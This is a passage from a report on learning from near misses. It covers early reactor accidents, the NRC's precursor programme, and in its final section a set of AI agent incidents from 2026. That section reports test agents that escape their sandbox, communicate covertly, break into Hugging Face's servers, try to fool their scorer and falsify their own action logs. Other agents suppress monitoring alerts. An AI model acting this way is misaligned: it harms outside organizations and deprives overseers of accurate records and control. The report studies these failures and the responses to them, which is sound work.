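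Thompson himself may have done as much as his survey to bring the lessons of the accidents into regulation. He chaired the ACRS in the year of the SL-1 accident and was an AEC commissioner in 1969 and 1970, while the agency was completing the General Design Criteria. His roles make it more likely that the accidents influenced the criteria, but they don't show which ones.

### A failure in a licensed reactor

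The AEC had not licensed any of the four wrecked reactors, which might explain why their lessons reached licensing so slowly. Westinghouse owned and ran the Westinghouse Testing Reactor, about 20 miles south-east of Pittsburgh, to test materials and components. *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* confirms that this reactor, by contrast, had a licence, at first for 20 megawatts, although its design power was 60.

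On 3 April 1960 the reactor's staff were studying how it behaved as its water began to boil. They cut the flow of cooling water from 15,000 gallons a minute to 5,250 and raised the power towards 40 megawatts. At 8:35 p.m. the power began to fall for no apparent reason, and within about two minutes it was down to 17 megawatts. One fuel element had melted and blocked its cooling channels, and the steam in them had reduced the reactivity. The operators did not recognize the drop as abnormal. An automatic control rod withdrew as far as it could, and the operators withdrew others by hand to restore the power. Radiation alarms began at 8:40, after the power had returned to about 38 megawatts, and the operators scrammed the reactor at 8:44.

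Nobody received an excessive dose, and Westinghouse later put the reactor back into service. The AEC's licensing division investigated the failure and blamed it on too little cooling, a badly bonded fuel element, or both. Westinghouse then re-examined about 100 unused elements from the same batch and found dozens of defects.

Unlike the others, this accident happened at a private, licensed reactor, and its investigators worked for the division that reviewed new plants. Yet none of the nine requirements in the table has a documented link to it. It could easily have come up during the argument over Part 100, because the Atomic Industrial Forum wanted to exempt test reactors and a Westinghouse representative sat on the subcommittee that proposed the exemption. The AEC kept test reactors in the rule, but Mazuzan and Walker do not mention the accident as a reason.

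The operators' mistake also had precedents. Thompson lists two earlier cases, at Hanford in 1954 and in an experimental aircraft reactor in Idaho in 1958, in which the power seemed to fall and the control rods came out in response. The operators near Pittsburgh did not learn from these cases through the licensing of their reactor.

### How much the accidents mattered

A sceptic can go further and argue that the accidents hardly affected regulation. The index of Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, the standard history of the period, lists SL-1 on three pages and has no entry for NRX or Chalk River. The AEC placed its regulators under a separate director in March 1961, ten weeks after SL-1 exploded, but the AEC was responding to older complaints about its double role and its licensing procedures, which the Fermi case had made familiar to Congress. On this view, the agency's rules came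 from lawsuits, congressional pressure and the price of land near cities.

The sceptic is largely right about siting and organization. Mazuzan and Walker include experience with government reactors among the sources of the 1962 rule, but they mean the practice of putting those reactors in remote places. They credit none of the four accidents in their chapter on the rule.

The index is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mazuzan and Walker wrote about commissioners, committees and courts, and an engineer who redesigned a control rod because of SL-1 would not appear in their book. The book also ends in 1962, before the AEC had drafted any general criteria for rods, feedback or shutdown. EBR-I does have a substantial place in it, because the ACRS cited that accident in the Fermi dispute.

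A harder objection is that the AEC would probably have written much the same criterion limiting the reactivity of a single rod even without the accidents. By 1967 it was reviewing plants far larger than SL-1, and every application contained calculations of what a stuck or ejected rod might do. A drafter could have found a reason for the limit in SL-1, in BORAX-I, or in any of these applications.

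## What a small accident can tell about a large one

A regulator who changes a rule after a small accident assumes that a large one could start the same way. Engineers call an event a precursor if it contains part of the sequence leading to a much worse accident. In the 1950s, reviewers judged the importance of such events by argument alone. Since 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator, has tried to calculate how close each one came to disaster.

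Disasters are too rare to give a precise estimate of how often they happen. From 1969 to 1979 American commercial reactors ran for a total of 432 years and had one accident with severe core damage, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. That suggests a rate of 2.3 accidents per thousand reactor-years, but with 90 percent confidence limits, the true rate could be anywhere from one in about 90 reactor-years to one in 8,400. Lesser failures are far more common and could narrow this range if someone can work out how each one relates to a disaster.

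### Adding up near misses

The tool for this is the event tree, which the NRC's Reactor Safety Study used in 1975 to estimate the risk of nuclear power. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside electricity, and branches at each safety system that has to respond, depending on whether the system works. The chance of core damage along one path is the product of the probabilities on that path. In 1978 a group reviewing the study recommended that the NRC analyse real events in the same way. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the next summer, shortly after Three Mile Island (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

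If a disturbance has happened, the analysts calculate the chance that the safety systems still working would have failed too. If staff found a safety system broken but no disturbance occurred, the analysts estimate the chance of a disturbance during the time it was broken, and multiply that by the chance that the backups would have failed.

Suppose that a group of reactors has run for 500 reactor-years and reported three events (the numbers are invented):

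- One plant lost its outside electricity. Its diesel generators fail one time in 100 and its last backup fails one time in 10, so the chance of core damage was 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- A test at another plant found that the emergency pumps had been broken for a tenth of a year. Something that requires these pumps happens about once a year, and the backup fails one time in 10. The chance was 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
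- A fire at a third plant disabled most of the safety equipment and left a chance of 0.2.

The estimated frequency of core damage is then

(0.001 + 0.01 + 0.2) / 500 = 0.0004 per reactor-year

or 0.4 per thousand reactor-years. The sum in brackets, 0.211, is the number of core-damage accidents to expect if the same three events happened again and luck decided the rest. The fire supplies 95 percent of it, so the result depends almost entirely on how well the analysts judged the worst event.

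In the first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (June 1982), Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, picked 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors. They called 52 of these significant because the chance of severe core damage was about one in a thousand or more. Human error played a part in 38 percent of the significant precursors. For the whole period, they estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years.

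The upper figure comes from adding up a value for each event and dividing the total by 432. Three Mile Island counts as 1 because its core was damaged. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama counts as 0.39. A 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, in which a light bulb knocked out many of the plant's instruments, counts as 0.25. The other 49 events together add about 0.3. The total is 1.94, which gives 0.0045.

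### The argument over the estimate

The industry did not welcome this result. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, put the average from published risk assessments of individual plants at about 0.3 per thousand reactor-years. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which grew out of the industry's response to Three Mile Island (EPRI Journal, 1980), concluded that Minarick and Kukielka's figure was thirty times too high.

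Part of INPO's reduction came from counting years of operation into 1982 without adding any precursors from the last few years, as Minogue, the NRC's research director, noted. INPO had also allowed for the expected benefit of repairs made after Three Mile Island. That benefit belongs in a forecast, but not in an estimate of how safe reactors were before the repairs, in 1975 for example.

INPO also thought the study gave operators too little credit for coping with failures. This objection is harder to settle, as the Browns Ferry fire shows. The core would have been damaged if high-pressure cooling had failed and the operators had then been unable either to lower the reactor's pressure or to supply cooling water at low pressure. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) compared the probabilities that the two groups used.

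| Failure during the fire | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |

INPO's figures give

0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01) = 0.0035

and the same calculation with the study's figures gives 0.325, which the rest of its event tree raises to 0.39. The two estimates for one well-documented fire differ more than a hundredfold, and neither group made a mistake in arithmetic. They disagreed about how likely the operators were to get broken equipment working again in time.

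Some of the study's assumptions were crude. In February 1973 staff at Maine Yankee found that ice from a storm earlier that day had jammed a valve supplying one emergency pump and partly jammed another. The study nevertheless lists the failure as lasting 360 hours, or half a month, apparently because the analysts assumed that a fault found in a routine test had existed for half the time since the previous test.

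A subcommittee of the ACRS, chaired by David Okrent, reviewed the method in February 1983. According to the minutes (ACRS 1983), an NRC staff member objected that counting Three Mile Island as 1 biased the estimate. He had a point. If ten plants each have an event with a one-in-ten chance of core damage, the chances add up to one accident, which is right on average. If one of the cores then melts, and the analyst counts it as 1 and the other nine events as 0.1 each, the total rises to 1.9.

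Basin and colleagues worked for the same firm as Minarick and Kukielka but formed a separate team. They concluded that the method ranked events reasonably well but that the overall frequency was only a rough indicator of past performance. Minogue called that frequency the least reliable of the results. William Cottrell, who directed the centre responsible for the original study, had written in its preface that the estimate might be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred.

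After the reviews the contractors lowered their range slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per thousand. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at 0.16 per thousand. The reforms that followed Three Mile Island probably contributed to the fall, but two years of data are too few to show by how much. Some of the fall also reflects the absence of an accident to count as 1 in those two years. Without its three largest events, the figure for the 1970s drops to about 0.7. Sattison thinks later changes in the models and selection criteria make it inappropriate to draw an overall trend in risk from the programme's reports.

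The NRC still runs the programme and now uses a separate risk model for each plant. Under its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if it carried at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and as a significant precursor if that chance was at least one in a thousand.

### Accidents that are not on the tree

An event tree can show how close a plant came to an accident only if somebody has already imagined that accident. Edward Teller's committee had the same difficulty with its trials on paper. Minarick and Kukielka used standard trees for four kinds of disturbance and drew special ones for events that did not fit. At Rancho Seco the reactor cooled too fast, which can crack a steel vessel that is still under pressure, and Minogue thought this arguably belonged to a class that no risk assessment had covered. Sattison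 reported that in 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors and another 53 events that might have been significant but were impractical to analyse or too poorly described. The programme left those 53 out of its totals, although nobody had shown that they were harmless.

An important fault can also receive a low score. In June 1980 a reactor at Browns Ferry failed to scram properly. The analysts put the event's chance of core damage at only about 3 in 10,000, largely because the scram system had worked not long before. Minogue still considered it an important precursor because it raised doubts about scram systems in general. An analyst scoring the frequent rod jams at NRX one at a time would probably have given most of them low scores too.

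Some events never reach the analysts. Minarick told the NRC's commissioners in July 1982 that his team had screened a tenth of the reports again to check its work (*Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"*, NRC, 1982). From the precursors it had missed, the team estimated that it had found 83 percent of those in the files. But the files were incomplete, because utilities did not have to report a loss of the main feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor, unless something else went wrong too. The accident at Three Mile Island began with such a loss. The study also left out failures during a shutdown that could not have happened in normal operation, so it would have excluded an explosion like the one at SL-1, which was shut down for maintenance. The programme first analysed events in shut-down reactors in its report for 1990.

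A large reactor core can melt with every control rod in place if it loses its cooling, because its decay heat is so great. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island produced about 2,770 megawatts of heat at full power. A few hours after a shutdown, its decay heat would still be about 28 megawatts, nine times what SL-1 produced when it was running. SL-1's decay heat at the same stage would have been 0.03 megawatts. But SL-1 was more sensitive to the movement of a single rod. It depended on five rods and could become prompt critical when a man lifted one of them. A large power reactor has dozens, and each controls a small share of its reactivity.

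None of the four accidents between 1952 and 1961 began with decay heat melting a core after a successful shutdown. Someone who ranked the dangers of commercial plants by what had destroyed small reactors would have put runaway power first and paid too little attention to keeping the core covered with water.

### A loose liner at Fermi

The Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit is a fairer test, because reviewers had explicitly applied the lesson of a small accident to it. Fermi did not have EBR-I's positive coefficient, but some of its fuel melted on 5 October 1966.

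This account comes from *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum 2013), by an engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that criticizes the industry's safety record. Liquid sodium entered the bottom of the reactor, and a steel cone turned it upward into the core. Late in construction, the builders screwed zirconium plates onto the cone, which were meant to spread out molten fuel so that it could cool if the core ever melted. Two of the plates broke loose, and the sodium carried one up against the underside of the core, where it blocked about 97 percent of the flow to two fuel assemblies. Nearly 40 percent of one assembly melted, and about 25 percent of the other.

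EBR-I did not have this part, so nobody could have learned from it that the part was a hazard. W. Bennett Lewis came closer to a warning when he said after the NRX accident that additional safety devices might cause a quite different accident, as did Harvey Brooks when he predicted that the surprises in a new reactor would often concern details that seem trivial. Both remarks were too general to lead an engineer to check those particular screws.

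Fermi also had its own warning signs. In June 1966 workers noticed that the sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25 percent hotter than expected. In August some readings were 40 to 47 percent above the rest. The staff moved fuel assemblies around to even out the temperatures and carried on. Lochbaum argues that a proper investigation that summer could have prevented the meltdown, and he is probably right. Rearranging the fuel made some sense, since it might have shown whether the fault lay in the fuel or in the reactor, but it did not justify raising the power again before anyone had an explanation. The operators of the Westinghouse Testing Reactor had made a similar choice in 1960, when they withdrew control rods to restore power after an unexplained drop.

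### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling system under pressure. Operators normally judged how full the system was by the water level in this tank. With the valve open, the pressure fell and water elsewhere began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators thought the system was getting too full and cut back the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they realized the relief valve was open and shut a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, and its core was unharmed.

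Three Mile Island's second reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 28 March 1979 it lost its feedwater while running at nearly full power, and the same kind of valve stuck open. Here too the system appeared from the readings to be overfilling, so the operators cut back the emergency water. They took more than two hours to stop the leak. By then much of the core was uncovered, and about half of the core melted.

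The smaller event was a very good precursor to the larger one because both involved the same kind of valve, misleading reading and operator mistake. They differed mainly in power and in how long the valve stayed open.

The presidential commission on the accident found in 1979 that people had understood the warning. Bert Dunn, who analysed emergency cooling at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in February 1978 that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. He wanted the company to tell operators when they must not cut back the emergency water. Colleagues in another department worried that his instructions might lead operators to damage the system by filling it completely. Employees passed the question back and forth, and no new instructions had reached the company's customers when the accident happened. An NRC official had also pointed out the likely mistake in January 1978, but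 the NRC had not alerted the utilities either.

The operators at Three Mile Island did not know something that both their supplier and their regulator knew. Nobody had decided to keep it from them. Staff at the plant that had the incident could not instruct other plants, and the engineer who saw the danger needed another department's agreement to issue instructions.

The precursor study also missed the event. Minarick and Kukielka were working after Three Mile Island and knew what to look for, but they gave it a low probability of core damage. Minarick explained to the ACRS that the plant's report had included too little about the operators cutting back the emergency water. The study's list of 52 significant precursors does include an event at Davis-Besse less than three months later, when two feedwater pumps did not work properly in a test. Broken pumps were easy to recognize in a written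 report, but the operators' mistaken belief, the more dangerous part of the September incident, was not clear from the plant's account.

### Why a narrow escape can reassure

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss even when they know all the facts. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed. In another, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to take the risk.

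This is partly reasonable, because if nobody knows how dangerous storms are, each one that a rover survives is weak evidence that they are not very dangerous. But that reasoning does not justify the reaction of Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who had been told the odds. Earlier luck did not change those odds.

Later work limits this finding. In experiments about hurricanes, published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that participants took fewer precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more if they saw it as one that almost had. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley reported in 2016 that American airlines had improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those in which it was harder to see. Airline records are less artificial evidence than a story about a rover, but they make it harder to tell what caused the improvement.

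The staff at Fermi may have reasoned like the participants with the rover. They had seen strange temperatures in June and again in August, and nothing had melted.

### When a small accident gives a useful warning

The first condition is that the two accidents share a mechanism, and whether they do depends on how broadly one describes it. The bowed rods of EBR-I had nothing to do with Fermi's loose plate, except that in both reactors a part moved that the designers had expected to stay put. That description is too vague to help anyone decide what to fix. The most useful description is usually broad enough to cover both accidents but specific enough to suggest a remedy. At NRX, the supervisor assumed that the rods had dropped into the core when their red lights went out. At Three Mile Island, a light went out when the control system sent the relief valve a signal to close, and the operators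 took this to mean that it had closed. The physics of a heavy-water research reactor and a large power plant had little in common in these accidents, but both needed instruments that showed a part's actual position.

Evidence of how an accident happened has to survive. At SL-1, investigators found the central rod jammed in the position it was in when the explosion occurred. At Davis-Besse, the decisive evidence was less durable because it was what the operators had seen and thought for twenty minutes.

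Disclosure does little good unless the information reaches people who can act on it. The British government kept Penney's report on Windscale secret for thirty years. The facts about Davis-Besse were in reports and memos that few operators had any reason to read. The second failure is easier to overlook. Sattison says nuclear plants now comply almost completely with the duty to report, because the NRC has inspectors on site and the penalties are severe. But someone still has to recognize what is important in a report and pass it on.

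The four early accidents weaken the case for an independent investigator. The owners investigated all of them and generally explained the technical causes well. The AEC's board on SL-1 even criticized the AEC harshly. Independence matters more when the cause lies in management or in the conduct of the staff, because those responsible may describe it vaguely or leave it out. For example, the British Atomic Energy Authority's memorandum on Windscale put its operators' faults of judgment first.

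Finally, someone must have the power to change designs or procedures, and be willing to use it before every doubt is settled. Argonne rebuilt EBR-I's core with rigid fuel, and the Canadians gave NRX slower and more reliable rods. Dunn had correctly diagnosed the problem and had a specific remedy more than a year before Three Mile Island, but he lacked the power to put it into effect. After the accident, the NRC used its authority, and plants changed their equipment and training.

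Davis-Besse had another serious incident in June 1985. The plant lost its main feedwater, an operator cut off the emergency feedwater by mistake, and the pressurizer relief valve again failed to close. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at about one in a hundred. This time the operators shut the valve behind the relief valve, restored the emergency feedwater by hand and used an emergency pump to inject water into the reactor.

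## AI incidents of 2026 and the response to them

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps with little human direction. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack injured no one.

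In this report, an AI incident is an event short of a catastrophe in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside its authorization. Several came to light in 2026. The Hugging Face breach is the best documented, because the victim, the developer and an outside group each investigated it and published their findings.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the safeguards that block such work for its customers. It relied instead on a sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

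Some of the tasks are probably impossible. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22 percent, that no model has ever solved. The benchmark's designers put the impossible share at 30 to 40 percent, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The impossible share can be no higher than 22 percent unless some of the recorded solutions were cheats.

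About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can.

An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time tended to look for another way to pass. The agents could install software from a shared service inside OpenAI, and some found they could leave each other messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 22 percent that were unsolved. Agents also used previously unknown flaws in the same service to reach the internet, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13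 July.

The agents got in with login credentials that people had left exposed online and through flaws in Hugging Face's own software. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from access to one server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They could have done much more damage with that access than they did. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, which all seemed to concern cybersecurity benchmarks.

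### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's report lists several occasions on which its staff or its monitoring systems noticed the agents' behaviour before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet against the rules | No action recorded |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
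| 4–5 July | The shared service crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Resumed its cyber tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Stopped ExploitGym, found the link and told Hugging Face |
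| 21 July | | Announced publicly that its models were responsible |

Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The responders had repaired the weaknesses they knew of and reported one to JFrog, the service's maker, but the agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. The responders seem to have treated the event mainly as a software fault. They did not find out why the agents had attacked the service, so the same models went back to the same impossible tasks.

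The responders of 27 June had seen the message board, which was the clearest sign of this. OpenAI writes that when the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents dealt with the crash a week later, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to them. As at Davis-Besse, the warning had not reached the people who could act on it.

OpenAI then discovered its own part in the attack largely by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate break-in, in which agents had gained control of some of OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating that break-in, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI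 attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company did need hindsight to see this in May, when the agents had done little harm. But by 5 July it knew that agents under test had taken control of a shared service, which was reason enough to keep the tests closed for longer than two days.

### Why the agents attacked

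OpenAI and METR explain the attack differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and that Hugging Face was a likely place to find them because it hosts benchmark material. Hugging Face's investigators thought so too.

METR found that the agents did not need the solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, more than two days before the attack, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag another way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

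METR had better evidence of motive than Hugging Face did, because it could read the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face saw only what they did on its servers. The two explanations also overlap. On 8 July agents were asking each other for public material about the tasks, and the private benchmark files they copied on 12 July might have helped with either purpose.

The scorer did not run the check that the agents were trying to defeat. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

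Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied, always in small and obvious trials. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, yet METR found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use other logs, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

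OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. The research model learned by trial and error, with a reward for each completed task, including some that agents had completed by cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. The explanation is credible, but no outsider has checked it.

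### What METR could check

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. The researchers received the main message board's contents and transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI employees.

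On the first visit, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this sample was incomplete, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first sample. OpenAI chose these with a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test the larger set, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This was a good check, and it was possible only because OpenAI had agreed to share more than it first offered.

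METR's investigation also had considerable limits. METR could not run the research model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the behaviour in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. Nearly everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

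METR's report is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI is the main source for what its staff knew beforehand and why they let the tests continue. The two reports fill some of each other's gaps. For example, Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, but METR's report at least summarizes them.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from redactions it marks in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR's researchers stand by those conclusions, but they admit they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider that risk.

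The researchers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of the analyzing agents described a deceptive attempt to alter Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

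According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a full investigation would examine which training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies addressed the cause, and that it could take weeks or months. Nobody has published an independent investigation of that kind.

### Other incidents

Like OpenAI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agents that attacked outsiders during tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) described a fourth case in September.

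METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. It cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. These other incidents make it less likely that the message board was peculiar to one research model.

In Australia, an agent read nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal government server. The government opened a forensic investigation, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) lists the country's Medicare statistics service among the systems that agents entered during training or evaluation.

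The incidents continued after the companies tightened their controls. On 20 September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access during a training run, and the model contacted an outside chatbot. In October, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff while the company Trajectory Labs was running an evaluation. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three such events and reports that the agents reached no private data.

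Nobody has published a reliable total of incidents. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. These figures measure different things, since one incident can affect several organizations and many of the agents' attempts may have failed.

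### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym on 20 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Four days later it shut down a related version that it had not identified at first.

In its August report, the company promises stricter isolation for agents under test and software that monitors their written reasoning. Under a new rule in the report, if on-call staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

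OpenAI believes that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be right, but the company developed and tested the system after studying that attack, so the result shows little about how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. The lack of alerts was also only part of the problem. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the responders had identified both the test and the message board but let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake more directly than better monitoring does.

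The incident of 20 September was an early test of the new arrangements. According to International Business Times UK's summary of California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring had improved more than its ability to stop a run.

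OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that some agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It gave the fairly modest assurance that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

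Two outside groups, METR and Redwood, also found weaknesses at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year. They reported the results on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. That month OpenAI itself reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

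### Promises and legal powers

Most of the responses in 2026 were voluntary.

| Response | Who decided on it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training and testing | The companies | Nobody, since a company can resume when it likes |
| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Nobody |
| The 30-minute rule and other internal requirements | OpenAI | Its staff, for as long as the company keeps the rules |
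| Outside evaluators embedded in the companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nobody, apart from any contracts they sign |
| White House accord of 29 September | The president and six companies | Nobody |
| Subpoena of 30 September | California's attorney general | OpenAI |
| Lawsuit of 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI, if the court orders changes |

Voluntary measures can still disrupt a company's plans. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. This could also matter a great deal if the evaluators can see more than METR saw in August.

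The White House accord addresses similar issues. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls and use outside auditors, but no court can enforce the agreement. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

Official investigations carry more weight because a company cannot decline to take part. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry to Reuters. The same day, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, and he sued the company on 16 November.

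Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Both are much older than any law on AI.

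He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. He also asks for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

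or about as much as METR spent in computing credits during its investigation. A court could count violations in other ways, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

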